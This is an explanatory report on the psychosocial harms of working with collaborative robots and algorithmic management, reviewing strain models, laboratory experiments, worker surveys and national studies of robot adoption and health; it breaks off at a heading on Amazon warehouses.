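# Non-physical harms of working with collaborative robots and algorithmic management

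## What counts as harm when the robot touches no one?

Robots and scheduling software can harm the people who work with them without any physical contact. These harms are stress, a faster pace of work, less control over the job and a loss of trust, along with the exhaustion and illness that may follow. They come from how these systems pace, direct and record the work, so a plant with no recorded accidents can still have many of them.

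A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm or mobile robot designed to share a workspace with people without a fence. Its makers limit its speed and force, or have it stop when somebody comes close. Algorithmic management is software that does some or all of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting hours or pace, and monitoring or rating performance. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2025), an editorial in a Scandinavian occupational health journal, describes how this software has spread from platform work into logistics, retail and healthcare. Cobots are still rare. *Digital technologies at work and psychosocial risks* (Urzí Brancati, 2024) reports that 3% of workers in a 2022 survey by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, worked with one. Digital pacing, broadly defined, is much more common. In 2025, 48% of workers told the same agency that digital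 tools set the speed of their work.

That second figure comes from *Psychosocial risks at work* (EPRS, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The briefing attributes such risks to how employers organise work, not to workers' personal resilience. Psychosocial hazards are features of how work is designed or managed that can damage health through stress, such as excessive pace or lack of control. The International Labour Organization links more than 840,000 deaths a year to risks of this kind, according to *Long hours, stress and harassment are causing hundreds of thousands of early deaths* (UN News, 2026). That estimate covers long hours, job insecurity and bullying in every sort of workplace, so it is not a count of deaths caused by robots or software.

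### Where the pace comes from

Suppose a worker assembles gearboxes beside a cobot. The arm picks up a housing, holds it at chest height while the worker fits a bearing and four screws, carries it to a tray and fetches the next one. The worker needs about 45 seconds, but the production engineer has programmed a 60-second cycle. This leaves about 15 seconds of slack, when the worker has finished and is waiting or resting. The worker uses that time to stretch, talk to the person at the next bench, or catch up after a screw has gone in crooked.

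Now the engineer shortens the cycle to 50 seconds. The arm can wait less between movements instead of moving faster. The worker's slack falls to 5 seconds, so they are busy for 90% of each hour instead of 75%, and output rises by a fifth. The robot still stays within every limit on its speed and contact force.

In this cell, the robot's program sets the pace. It also sets the order of tasks, because the arm presents the parts in only one sequence. Monitoring consists of a log of cycle times and stoppages. The log shows that a cycle ran long, but not whether a faulty screw or a tired worker caused the delay. A supervisor decides whether to treat the log as a record of the machine or of the person.

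In a warehouse, one program can do all of this. A picker, who collects items for customers' orders, carries a handheld scanner that shows one item and its shelf at a time. Scanning the item brings up the next one. The picker never sees the full list, so they cannot collect the heavy boxes first or leave the far aisle until after the break. The software computes the sequence from the waiting orders and compares the picker's speed with a target. The scanner that assigns the work also records the time of each scan, and a long gap may show up on a supervisor's screen as idle time. The picker may have no way to find out how the target was set, whereas the gearbox worker can at least complain to the engineer about the cycle.

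Both of these machines behave the same way every day, but a learning machine, meaning a robot or program whose behaviour is adjusted from data, might not. Suppose the cobot's software times each handover using the worker's past movements, and its designers have set it to reduce the time the arm spends waiting. If the worker is quick on Monday, the arm brings the housings sooner on Tuesday, and the worker has less slack even though no one has reprogrammed the cell. If the designers had set it for comfort instead, the software could use the same data to slow the arm late in the shift. In either case, the risk assessment made at installation would no longer describe how the machine behaves.

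Warehouse software can raise targets by learning from how fast pickers work. Suppose it sets each month's target at the rate that only the fastest quarter of pickers exceeded the month before, so three-quarters of the staff fell short of it. Some of them speed up to avoid a warning and go slightly over the target to be safe. The next month's target is then higher, though no manager has decided to raise it. Working fast on a good day helps set the standard for bad days, so pickers who notice this have a reason to hold back.

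### Hazard, response, outcome

In a case like the gearbox cell, the hazard, the response and the outcome are easily confused. The 50-second cycle is a hazard, the tension the worker feels while trying to keep up is a response, and exhaustion after some months, or a spell of sick leave, is an outcome. Leka and Jain (2024), in *Conceptualising work-related psychosocial risks*, complain that both scientific and policy writing confuse causes with outcomes, for instance by listing work-related stress as a risk when it results from exposure to one.

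This distinction affects what employers do. A company that treats stress as the hazard will probably buy its staff a relaxation course, whereas one that identifies the cycle time as the hazard can lengthen the cycle. European law leans towards the second approach. Urzí Brancati points out that the EU's framework directive on safety at work requires employers to alleviate "work at a predetermined work-rate", which describes the gearbox cell fairly well. The distinction also limits what a study can show. An experiment in which people grow tense beside a fast robot does not show that anyone falls ill, and a rise in sick leave after a robot arrives does not show which feature of the new job caused it.

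The four harms fall at different points on this chain. Work intensification (more effort required in each hour of work) and loss of autonomy (less control over the order, method, pace and timing of one's work) are hazards. Stress is the response. Leka and Jain use the World Health Organization's definition of stress as the reaction people may have to demands and pressures that do not match their knowledge and abilities and that challenge their ability to cope.

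Low trust is harder to classify as a harm, partly because it can mean either that workers distrust an employer who collects data on them or that they misjudge the machine itself. Urzí Brancati observes that trust problems with machines can lead to over-reliance as well as under-use, so more trust is not always better. A person's reliance on a machine should match how reliable it is, a match known as trust calibration.

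One harm can cause another. A picker who cannot choose the order of tasks cannot alternate heavy items with light ones, so the same number of picks takes more effort. In this way, a loss of autonomy leads to work intensification. With no time or energy to spare, the picker stops helping colleagues and gets less help in return. A picker who also suspects that management sees every gap between scans as laziness will naturally skip short rests to avoid that judgment, which makes the work harder still.

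### Two models of strain

*Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (Karasek, 1979) gives the best-known account of how pace and control act together. It argues that researchers got contradictory results because some studied only the pressures of a job and others only the freedom it allowed. Executives and assembly-line workers could both have stressful jobs, yet they differed greatly in how satisfied they were. Karasek suspected that the missing variable was what workers could do about the pressure.

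The model has two dimensions. Job demands are the sources of stress in the work, chiefly the load and the time available for it. Decision latitude is the worker's potential control over tasks and conduct during the working day, and Karasek measured it through authority to make decisions and use of skill. Crossing the two gives four kinds of job:

| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Low latitude** | passive job | high-strain job |
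| **High latitude** | low-strain job | active job |

Karasek expected mental strain to follow the excess of demands over latitude. In its simplest form:

strain = demands − latitude

A machine can therefore raise strain in two ways. Shortening the gearbox cycle raises demands without changing latitude. Hiding the picker's task list lowers latitude, and the model predicts more strain even if the number of picks per hour stays the same. Doing both moves a worker towards the high-strain corner. Karasek regarded the main practical lesson as being that an employer could reduce strain by giving workers more say over how they do the job, without cutting the demands on which output may depend. The model also predicts that active jobs should build competence and passive ones should reduce it, which is a reason to worry about a cobot that leaves its human partner with little to do.

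Karasek tested the model with national surveys of working men in Sweden and the United States. The analysis left out women because, by Karasek's account, housework complicated the picture for them. In the United States, an estimated 43% of the tenth of workers with the most job strain had fairly severe symptoms of depression, compared with 17% of the tenth with the least. In Sweden the figures were 30% and 11%. For exhaustion, they were 34% and 11% in the United States and 49% and 20% in Sweden. The Swedish survey also interviewed the same people in 1968 and 1974, and men whose job strain had risen in between tended to report more symptoms, which makes it harder to argue that gloomy people simply end up in bad jobs.

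The data gave less support to the idea that high demands and lack of control make each other worse. If they do, losing control should hurt much more in a fast job than in a slow one, whereas if their effects merely add up, it should hurt about as much in either. Karasek found only moderate evidence that they make each other worse, and conceded that the "excess" formula is often impossible to distinguish from simple addition. Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Job Demands–Resources Theory*, a review by Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel (2022), cites an analysis of long-term studies that found its strongest evidence that control and workplace support protect against exhaustion, but judged the evidence on high demands combined with low latitude insufficient. There is good reason to think that taking choice away from workers is bad for them, but it is much less certain that giving it back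 would make a punishing pace harmless.

The job demands-resources model, which Demerouti and others proposed in 2001, keeps Karasek's job demands but broadens control into job resources. Job demands are everything the work requires of a person, including pace, volume, concentration and emotional effort. Job resources are whatever helps the person meet those demands, including control, support, skill and rest. In this model, job strain means that demands exceed resources. Bakker and colleagues describe two processes. In one, high demands call for extra effort, which drains people and may lead to exhaustion and health problems. In the other, resources increase motivation. Resources also weaken the effect of demands on strain, which is called buffering.

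When a machine raises the pace, this model also predicts exhaustion, but the size of the effect depends on the rest of the job. A picker with a helpful supervisor, useful feedback and proper breaks should cope better with a fast shift than one without them, even if neither can choose the order of tasks. When a machine removes choice, the worker loses some motivation and some protection. Studies that follow workers over time give the model respectable support. Bakker and colleagues report a pooled analysis of 57 samples, with 37,324 people, in which demands predicted later burnout and resources predicted later engagement with work. The model's breadth is also a weakness, because researchers can label almost any feature of a job a demand or a resource once they know its effects. This makes the theory harder to refute than Karasek's.

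The theory also describes what Bakker and colleagues call a loss cycle. People under strain concentrate less well and make more mistakes, and the mistakes create new demands, which lead to further strain. A performance score might worsen this cycle in the warehouse, because errors could lower the score and a low score could bring closer supervision, but this is an inference from the theory.

Neither model treats machines as inherently bad for workers. A cobot that takes over the lifting removes a physical demand. Among other gains, Urzí Brancati lists robots that take people out of dangerous jobs and AI systems that take on dull, repetitive tasks, which are themselves a source of stress. The same cobot can reduce the strain on a worker's back while adding the mental work of monitoring its arm. Leka and Jain describe a line of research that counts time pressure among the "challenge" demands,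 which are tiring but can also motivate. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* argues that the software's effects depend on how and why an employer uses it, but describes the evidence for benefits as limited and largely theoretical.

### How researchers measure it

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, the only practical way to learn whether someone feels rushed, watched or worn out. But the same person usually reports both the hazard and the harm, and a worker who already feels low may rate the whole job more harshly. Karasek could partly check for this by comparing workers' ratings of the skill their jobs required with Swedish officials' ratings for each occupation. The two agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.69 in 1968) and led to much the same findings. Karasek had far less to compare with workers' ratings of demands, and accepted that calling a job demanding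 probably already expresses some feeling of stress.

Bakker and colleagues note that burnout questionnaires were not designed for diagnosis and that their scores correlate strongly with depression scores, at about 0.80. Exposure to algorithmic management is itself difficult to measure. A dedicated questionnaire exists, but it still needs validation, and some of its items suit gig workers better than warehouse staff.

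Laboratory studies often use the NASA-TLX, a workload scale developed at NASA in the 1980s. Immediately after a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands and their own performance, effort and frustration. The scale is quick to complete and can detect differences between, say, working with a slow robot and a fast one. However, it has no items on autonomy, monitoring or trust, and ratings taken after ten minutes in a laboratory are a poor guide to workload in the eighth hour of a shift.

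Researchers can use sensors to look for signs of stress without asking people how they feel. Heart rate tends to rise under stress, and skin conductance rises as the sweat glands respond to arousal. But heart rate also rises when someone lifts a box, and sweating depends on the temperature of the room. Researchers also can't tell fear from interest from either signal, which is a problem when participants have never stood next to a robot before.

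Sick leave comes closest to the outcome that matters. Bakker and colleagues cite a Swedish study of about 6,000 employees in which exhaustion predicted absences of 90 days or more over the following 44 months. But absence records depend on sick pay, and they leave out people who work while ill. They also leave out people who quit, so in a warehouse with high turnover the records may miss the workers who fared worst.

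## Does working beside a robot cause stress?

Working beside a robot can cause stress, at least during experiments. People grow tenser when the robot's arm moves fast, comes close or runs on its own, and less so when they can control it. It is much less clear that a collaborative robot makes a job more stressful than it was before, because few researchers have made that comparison and their results disagree. Fear of losing one's job to the machine also causes stress, but it is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

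Most of the experiments appear in a systematic review by Bassi, Orso and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*. They looked for studies, published up to April 2024, of stress, anxiety, depression or mental workload in people working with cobots in manufacturing. They kept 46 studies, of which 14 came from a database search that returned 2,393 records and 32 came from following up references, mainly in earlier reviews. They did not pool the results because the studies measured different things in different ways and many left out effect sizes. The review is therefore a fair guide to which features of a cobot raise stress, but not to how much they raise it.

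### Speed, distance and control

The early experiments used industrial robots and prototypes. In 2009, Kato and Arai reported in *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators* that people showed more emotional stress when a robot approached faster or came closer. A year later, Arai, Kato and Fujita varied the distance, the speed and whether people got notice of a movement. Their robot was a mobile prototype with two arms about the size of a person's. They recorded skin potential, a voltage that shifts by a few millivolts when a nervous person sweats, and participants rated their fear, surprise and discomfort from 0 to 6 after each movement. According to Bassi and colleagues, working 1 metre from the robot significantly raised the skin response and frightened participants, whereas working at 1.5 or 2 metres seemed to ease the reaction. The gearbox worker described earlier cannot keep that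 far away while fitting screws into a part that the arm is holding.

Later experiments with commercial cobots also linked faster movement to signs of stress. Gervasi, Aliev and colleagues (2022) had 42 people do an assembly task with different arm speeds, distances and degrees of control over the timing. Skin conductance was higher when the arm moved faster, at 1 metre per second. Lutin, Elprama, Cornelis and colleagues (2024) had 25 people work with a cobot in a slow and a fast mode. In the fast mode, people reported more stress and a heavier workload, and their skin conductance rose further above its resting level. The rise matched their reported stress, but no bodily measure predicted workload. A sensor might therefore detect that a worker is stressed but not that the workload is too heavy.

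A robot arm can make people tense even when it can't hit them. Koppenborg and colleagues (2017) put people in a virtual factory with a robot arm that moved at either 750 or 1,400 millimetres per second. Anxiety and mental workload were higher at the higher speed.

Speed alone does not explain the stress. In an experiment on handing over objects, Dehais and colleagues compared three robot motions. In the fastest, the robot did not account for the person's position or sense their grip. This motion produced the strongest skin response, and people found it the least safe and the hardest to read. The weakest skin response came with a medium-speed motion that the robot planned around the person and combined with grip sensing. The slowest motion lacked grip sensing and demanded the most physical effort from the person. Because the motions differed in several ways, the experiment cannot show which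 difference mattered, but slowing an arm down will not help much if it is awkward to work with.

In *Stress in manual and autonomous modes of collaboration with a cobot*, Pollak, Paliga and colleagues (2020) studied the role of control by having participants work with a cobot in a manual and an autonomous mode. The questionnaire separated how threatening a situation seems (primary appraisal) from how able people feel to cope with it (secondary appraisal). Secondary appraisal was higher in the manual mode, meaning that participants felt better able to cope. Heart rate was higher in the autonomous mode. Exertion is unlikely to explain this, since operating the arm probably takes at least as much effort as letting it run.

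Other experiments in the review had similar results. When people could set the cobot's speed themselves, they were less stressed in one study and had a lower mental load in another. Van Dijk and colleagues found that mental demands fell when the person had more autonomy and when the cobot worked more slowly, much as Karasek's model would predict.

Most of these experiments concern how fast the arm moves, not the pace of the work. Bassi and colleagues suggest keeping arms below 500 millimetres per second to limit stress, but the engineer in the gearbox example could respect that limit and still shorten the cycle. Fewer experiments deal with pace itself. Besides Van Dijk's, there is one by Messeri and colleagues, who found the most stress when the cobot's pace served only to push up the person's output, however stressed that person was. (In a related experiment, people who followed the cobot's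 instructions showed more stress than people who led the task.)

A cobot can also give people more to keep track of. Brunzini and colleagues had participants replace the oil filter of a tractor engine, and stress scores changed by 54% in the phase when they also had to count backwards. An operator who watches a cobot's arm while fitting a part has to divide their attention in a similar way.

Clear signals from the robot may reduce this burden. In a virtual-reality experiment by Arntz and colleagues, text panels, lights and gestures from the cobot lowered stress and frustration. But Kato and Arai had earlier found that adding voice guidance and an optical pointer to written instructions increased stress. Each signal also demands attention, so designers probably have to test each one to see whether it helps. Newer experiments test such features together. In *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety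 in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026) had 80 people do assembly tasks with a cobot, either taking turns with it or working in step with it, and varied its signals and reliability.

### Compared with a colleague, or with working alone

Nearly all of this evidence compares one way of running a cobot with another. It can show that a fast arm is more stressful than a slow one, but not whether cobots themselves cause stress. That requires comparing them with a human partner or with unaided work, and the few studies that have done so have conflicting results.

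Mariscal and colleagues had people do an assembly task with either a human partner or a cobot that delivered the parts, and found no significant difference in stress. Lagomarsino and colleagues saw more signs of stress when people were helped by a cobot than by a person, judging partly by restless movements and self-touching. On a simulated injection-moulding line, Bettoni and colleagues found that working with a cobot was less mentally and physically demanding than working at a manual workstation. In an assembly task with large toy bricks, Fournier and colleagues found no significant effect on mental workload apart from the sense of time pressure.

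What a cobot is compared with probably matters as much as the cobot itself. It has an advantage when it replaces heavy, dull handwork, but not when it replaces a helpful colleague.

Only two of the 46 studies took place in real workplaces. Brun and Wioland interviewed operators at a food company, and most reported less stress and physical discomfort after the cobots arrived. Storm and colleagues (2023) recorded the heart rate variability of cobot workers in manufacturing firms. The workers spent more time in a state of focus with the cobot than without it, but they often cut themselves off from their surroundings. They may have been absorbed in the work or isolated, and heart data cannot be used to distinguish the two.

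### What students can show about workers

The 46 studies had 1,031 participants. Bassi and colleagues identified 61 as workers and 436 as students or researchers. The studies gave no occupation for another 514, and the review does not account for the remaining 20. Where studies reported age, the average was about 29. In *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction*, Wong, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 construction studies and found that most were still at the proof-of-concept stage, often with students who had never worked in construction. They also note that heavy physical work disturbs the signals from body sensors, which makes it difficult to repeat a laboratory study on site.

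Experiments on students can still show how people react to robots. If the same students sweat more beside a fast robot arm than beside a slow one, and the experimenter keeps everything else the same, then the speed caused the difference. There is no obvious reason why such a basic reaction should depend on having a factory job.

Students in experiments may react more or less strongly to a robot than workers would. Most students have never stood next to an industrial robot, and the novelty may exaggerate their response. *OSH related risks and opportunities for industrial human-robot interaction* (Heinold, Funk and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that stress may rise when a robot first arrives in a workplace and then seems to subside. But students also have no quota to meet and no supervisor reading the log, and they can go home when the session ends, so their reaction may be too mild. Because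 nobody knows which bias is larger, researchers can't correct for them.

These studies also cannot show what happens to a tense worker after a year. The reviewers found that 19 of the 46 were too short to reveal much about long-term effects, and that none measured symptoms of depression. Finding out whether people take more sick leave after an employer adopts robots requires company and health records.

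### Fear of replacement

Bassi and colleagues attribute some of the stress of working with cobots to concerns about job security, but they cite none of their 46 studies as evidence for this. The evidence has to come from workplaces, because a volunteer in a laboratory cannot lose their job to the cobot.

Slowing a robot arm may ease the tension of standing near it, but it does not address the fear of being replaced. A quick, quiet and reliable arm might even make that fear worse, because it looks more capable of doing the whole job. Yam, Tang and colleagues, in *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors*, conclude from several kinds of study that robots make people feel less secure in their jobs. Heinold and colleagues cite research linking job insecurity to depression, anxiety and emotional exhaustion. They also cite evidence that fear of job loss spikes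 soon after a robot arrives and then fades, as the early stress does.

According to Monash University's *New Study explores psychosocial risks of collaborative robots*, job insecurity and confusion about roles are common where employers bring in cobots, and workers feel especially threatened where they collaborate little with the machine. Herman Tse, who led the Australian research, thinks workers may take little collaboration as a sign that management intends to automate the work. If so, the problem could be widespread, since EU-OSHA notes that employers do not use most cobots for true collaboration.

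The Monash findings come from a literature review, an interview study and a survey. ISCRR, an Australian institute for research on workplace safety and compensation, published these and a final report between 2022 and 2024. The survey covered one multinational manufacturer in Victoria, where 137 people, or 46% of the plant's workers, responded. Results from one company can't be used to estimate how common the fear is, and workers who distrusted their employer may have been less willing to answer.

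*The Dual-Edged Sword Effect of Human–Robot Collaboration on Migrant Workers' Well-Being* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger survey, of rural migrants working in 12 factories in China that made electronics, cars, food or clothing. Wang and Zhang collected 445 usable questionnaires in October 2024 and surveyed the same people again two weeks later, ending with 382. Workers used a five-point scale to rate statements about, for instance, whether they collaborated with robots to solve problems at work and whether they worried that robots would take their jobs. The survey also covered "decent work", here meaning acceptable pay and hours, career prospects and recognition.

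Workers who reported more collaboration with robots also reported more decent work (a coefficient of 0.24) and more anxiety about being replaced (0.12). Well-being was higher among workers who reported more decent work and lower among those who reported more anxiety. Wang and Zhang estimated that the indirect link between collaboration and well-being was +0.110 through decent work and −0.043 through anxiety, so the gain outweighed the loss on average.

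The balance was different for workers who felt unsupported by their employer. The table compares workers one standard deviation below and above the average for perceived support. The bottom row is the sum of the two estimates.

| Link between robot collaboration and well-being | Low employer support | High employer support |
|---|---|---|
| Through decent work | +0.058 | +0.120 |
| Through anxiety about replacement | −0.103 | −0.023 (not significant) |
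| Sum | −0.045 | +0.097 |

With little support, the harm from anxiety was larger than the benefit from better work. With strong support, the effect through anxiety almost disappeared. Wang and Zhang did not test whether the combined effect on poorly supported workers differs from zero, so it is only a rough indication. It suggests that the same cobot could be good or bad for workers depending on how much support their factory gives them.

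The survey cannot prove that the robots caused any of this. All the answers came from the workers, two weeks is a short gap, and a company that treats its staff well may also give them better robots. Wang and Zhang recruited through the companies' human resources departments, which might have discouraged workers from complaining about pay or support.

The finding in China that more collaboration went with more fear appears to conflict with the Monash result, but the association is weak and both could be true. People who rarely encounter robots may think little about them, while among people who encounter them regularly, those who mainly watch them work may worry most.

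### What workers gain

The clearest benefit of cobots is that they can take over heavy lifting and repetitive movements. EU-OSHA's *Collaborative robot lifting parts in an automotive and industrial supplier* is a case study of a cobot that relieves workers of part of the load. In one experiment in the 2025 review, a robot controlled to add force to a person's own movements reduced physical demands and frustration. Less pain and fatigue should also leave workers with more energy for the other demands of the job.

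Workers often expect such gains. Heinold and colleagues asked 27 workers at three European manufacturers how they expected robots to change their jobs, and the answers were more positive than negative. Other studies they cite found more mixed expectations. Workers thought their physical load would fall but their workload would grow with the robot's productivity, and workers in a semiconductor factory were most often sceptical or uncertain.

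Paliga (2023), in *The Relationships of Human-Cobot Interaction Fluency with Job Performance and Job Satisfaction*, surveyed 200 operators who had worked with cobots every day for about six years on average. They rated their job satisfaction as moderately high to high. Satisfaction was higher among operators who found the interaction fluent, meaning that they coordinated well with the cobot and trusted it to do its part. This link was weaker for operators with a heavy workload (standardised coefficient 0.73) than for those with a light one (0.98).

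These figures call for caution. Ratings of fluency accounted for 80% of the variation in satisfaction, which is very high for a survey of this kind. The same questionnaire asked people whether they worked fluently with the robot and whether they were satisfied with that work, and many may have treated these as nearly the same question. The sample was also unusual for a shop floor, as 91% had a higher education degree. One respondent reported 35 years of working with robots, which is longer than cobots have existed. Paliga suggests that the operators did not fear replacement, but the survey did not ask about this. It also had no comparison group without cobots and could not include anyone who had disliked the work enough to leave.

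In EU-OSHA's survey, workers who worked with cobots reported more intense work, less autonomy, more surveillance and more time working alone than other workers did. These findings don't contradict the physical benefits, since a worker can lift less and still have to work faster. The survey also doesn't show that cobots caused these conditions, because the workplaces that buy cobots may already have been fast-paced and closely monitored.

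## What happens to workers' health when employers adopt robots?

When employers adopt robots, injuries often fall, but the work can get faster. In Norway, workers also took more sick leave, about half of it for muscle and joint problems. The effects on mental health vary between countries, and two studies of China have conflicting results. Most of this evidence concerns industrial robots, which usually run inside a cage, so only some of it applies to cobots.

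### Norwegian firms before and after their first robot

A manufacturer often buys a robot because orders are growing. Growing orders also mean overtime, which can make people ill, so sick leave may rise after the purchase even if the robot has no effect on health. Comparing the firm with one that never buys robots doesn't solve the problem, because the two probably differ in size, products and staff.

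Umblijs and Østbakken (2025), in *Sick of Robots*, compared Norwegian manufacturers that imported their first robot with others that did so at least five years later. They set firms that bought in 2006, for instance, against firms that bought in 2011 or later, and followed both groups from 2003 to 2010. Since both groups eventually bought robots, they should be fairly similar. The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

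effect = change in sick leave at early buyers − change in sick leave at later buyers

This comparison works only if sick leave would have followed the same trend in both groups without the robots. In the three years before the purchase, the trends did not differ significantly. The effect disappeared when the researchers assigned purchase years to the firms at random, as it should if the robots caused it. It remained when they left out firms that had also invested heavily in buildings or in imports other than robots around the same time.

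Trade records identified the firms that had imported robots, and a national register supplied each worker's doctor-certified sick leave, with the diagnosis. The main analysis covers people who stayed at the same firm from three years before the purchase to four years after it. On average, the robots added 1.7 days of sick leave a year, a rise of 14%. The effect depended heavily on the job:

| Workers | Extra sick leave per year |
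|---|---|
| Office workers | 0.4 days (not significant) |
| Engineers and technicians | 1.2 days |
| All blue-collar workers | 2.7 days |
| Blue-collar workers with routine tasks | 4.8 days |

Musculoskeletal diagnoses, such as back and shoulder problems, made up about half of the increase in sick leave among routine workers. Workers took longer leave for these problems, but no more of them took leave. Umblijs and Østbakken suspect repetitive strain from narrower tasks or faster work. They also found that the share of blue-collar workers fell after employers adopted robots, which may have left more work for those who stayed. The register records diagnoses but not the pace of work, so it cannot confirm either explanation. Injuries rose significantly only among engineers and technicians, some of whom install and repair the robots.

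Sick leave for psychological diagnoses did not rise significantly among workers who stayed with their employer, but this is weak evidence that robots don't affect mental health. The estimated increase was 0.18 days a year, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.4 days, and 0.4 days would be a third more than these workers took before. When Umblijs and Østbakken looked at whole firms, including people who joined or left, psychological leave rose by 0.6 days. Part of that increase occurred because workers with a history of such leave became less likely to quit.

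Norway pays workers their full wage for up to a year of illness and protects them well against dismissal, so the same back pain might lead to less sick leave elsewhere. The effect seems to be shrinking, from 2.7 days at firms that bought their first robot before 2009 to 1.3 days at those that bought later, perhaps because newer robots are safer.

### Borrowing another country's robots

Few countries have records that link robots to individual workers' health. Researchers therefore often estimate how many robots a region has from its mix of industries. They take the number of new robots per worker in each industry nationally and weight it by that industry's share of the region's workforce:

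rise in exposure = sum over industries of (share of the region's workers × new robots per worker)

Suppose a tenth of a region's workers make cars, the country's carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers, and no other industry adds any. The region's exposure then rises by 2 robots per thousand workers.

A change in workers' health that accompanies robot adoption may not be caused by the robots. Employers might automate because their workers are often ill, or an economic boom might bring both robots and overtime. To address this, economists use an instrumental variable, which predicts how many robots a region gets but affects its workers' health only through those robots.

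In *Does robotization affect job quality?*, Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer (2022) used robot adoption in South Korea as an instrument for robot adoption in Europe. They repeated the calculation above with Korean figures for new robots per worker, then used only the part of each European region's rise in robots that the Korean figures predicted. Stress among European workers does not lead Korean companies to buy robots, so this should remove reverse causation.

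The method can still fail if something affects the same industry worldwide. For instance, tougher competition could push Korean carmakers to buy robots and European ones to speed up their lines. The result held when Antón and colleagues controlled for Chinese imports and investment in computers. It also held when they used robots in Sweden, or in Australia and Switzerland, as the instrument. They found no effect among people in the same regions who worked in farming and services, where there are few robots.

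The study covered 80 regions in 12 EU countries from 1995 to 2005, when the number of robots rose from 0.8 to 2.1 per thousand workers. It used a European survey of employees to measure working conditions. One more robot per thousand workers worsened a region's score for work intensity by about 5 points out of 100. That score combines speed, deadlines and time pressure with how far machines, targets and other people set the pace. The same increase in robots raised the share of workers reporting work-related stress by 9.2 percentage points and the share reporting anxiety by 3.2. These figures are differences between regions. Average stress fell over the decade, from 29% to 20% of workers, but it fell less where robots spread more.

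Antón and colleagues found no significant effect on the physical environment or on workers' skills and discretion. In Karasek's terms, demands rose with no detectable change in decision latitude. However, the estimate for skills and discretion is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one for work intensity. Each regional average is based on only about 32 workers per survey round.

Between 2005 and 2015, robots had no measurable effect on any of these conditions. Factories may already have reorganised their work around robots, or they may have used the gains from higher productivity to improve conditions. The method was also less reliable for those years, because the number of robots grew little and the financial crisis hit some regions much harder than others. The finding that robots speed up work is fairly convincing for the decade to 2005, but whether it still holds is uncertain.

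### Why two studies of China disagree

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health*, concluded that robots improve workers' mental health in China. (Their measure of "industrial artificial intelligence" is the number of industrial robots.) Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Industrial robots and worker health in China*, found that robots harm both the physical and the mental health of manufacturing workers. Both used the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey, and estimated the robots in each city from its mix of industries. Both also used robots in US industries as an instrument, so the choice of instrument does not explain the disagreement. These differences might:

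| | Yang and colleagues | Yuan and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Survey years | 2014 only | 2010 to 2022 |
| Workers | all sectors together | manufacturing and other sectors separately |
| Average age | 39 | 52 |
| Comparison | different cities in one year | the same cities over time |
| Mental health questions | six, about the past month | seven, about the past week |
| Effect on mental health | better | slightly worse in manufacturing, slightly better elsewhere |

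The mix of workers accounts for part of the conflict. Yuan and Wang also found slightly better mental health outside manufacturing, and those workers outnumber the manufacturing workers in their data. If they had combined the two groups, the average effect would have been positive, as in the earlier study, but tiny. For a typical difference in robot numbers (one standard deviation), it would be less than 0.002 points on a four-point scale, whereas Yang and colleagues found gains of 0.02 to 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

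Much of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing different cities. China's most automated cities tend to be rich, such as those in the Pearl River Delta, and people there may feel better for reasons unrelated to robots. Yang and colleagues adjusted for local incomes, wages and unemployment, but these adjustments can't capture every difference between cities. Their instrument does not solve this, because it relies on the same local mix of industries and so gives the same cities high values. Yuan and Wang avoided the problem by following each city over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between cities.

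Timing may matter too. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher wages and shorter hours, and argue that robots were filling gaps left by a labour shortage. That is plausible for 2014, soon after Chinese factories began to install robots on a large scale. In the longer period, Yuan and Wang found some evidence that higher pay improved manufacturing workers' health less where robots were more common. They think robots weakened workers' position by making workers easier to replace.

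Yang and colleagues used only the 2014 survey because its questions on mental health differed from those in other years. Yuan and Wang's later study combined several years, and statistical adjustments may not fully make up for changes in the questions.

The later study is the better guide to manufacturing, but its evidence of mental harm is thin. A one-standard-deviation rise in robots lowered manufacturing workers' mental health score by 0.2% of its average. The effect on how they rated their general health was larger. The share who said their health had not worsened over the past year fell by 2.1 percentage points, from an average of 81%. The share with a recently diagnosed chronic disease rose by about half a percentage point. Neither study recorded whether individual workers had robots near them.

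### Injuries and mental health in the United States and Germany

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a US area's exposure to robots cut annual work injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers. In an earlier version of the study, the fall was 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing. But areas with more robots had more mental health problems and more deaths related to drugs or alcohol. In Germany, a similar rise in exposure made work 4% less physically intense and reduced disability by 5%, but had no significant effect on mental health or on satisfaction with work and life.

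In sciencenews.dk's *Automation is harmful to the mental health of its human co-workers*, Rania Gihleb attributes the difference between the American and German results to the fact that robots did not cause disruptive job losses in Germany. This fits with the fear of replacement described earlier. But the American results cover whole local labour markets, including people who had lost their jobs, while the German results follow individual workers, so some of the difference may come from who was in the data. The American deaths are better evidence about the effects of losing work to a robot than about the effects of working beside one.

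The German data also showed no effect on work intensity, which seems to contradict the European study. Antón and colleagues point out that those data could capture only differences between occupations. If a welder had to work faster but stayed in the same occupation, the data would not show it.

Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, confirmed the fall in American injuries but found that deaths at work rose. With 10% more exposure to robots, non-fatal injuries fell by 0.9% and fatal ones rose by 1.3%. The researchers estimate that robots led to about 33,000 fewer injuries and 42 more deaths a year between 1996 and 2010. Hospital admissions for mental disorders and for problems such as alcohol and drug abuse fell overall, which seems at odds with Gihleb's results. However, the benefit went mainly to young workers. Middle-aged people, who would find it harder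 to start again in another job, were admitted more often for alcohol and drug problems.

### Severe and minor injuries in Amazon's warehouses

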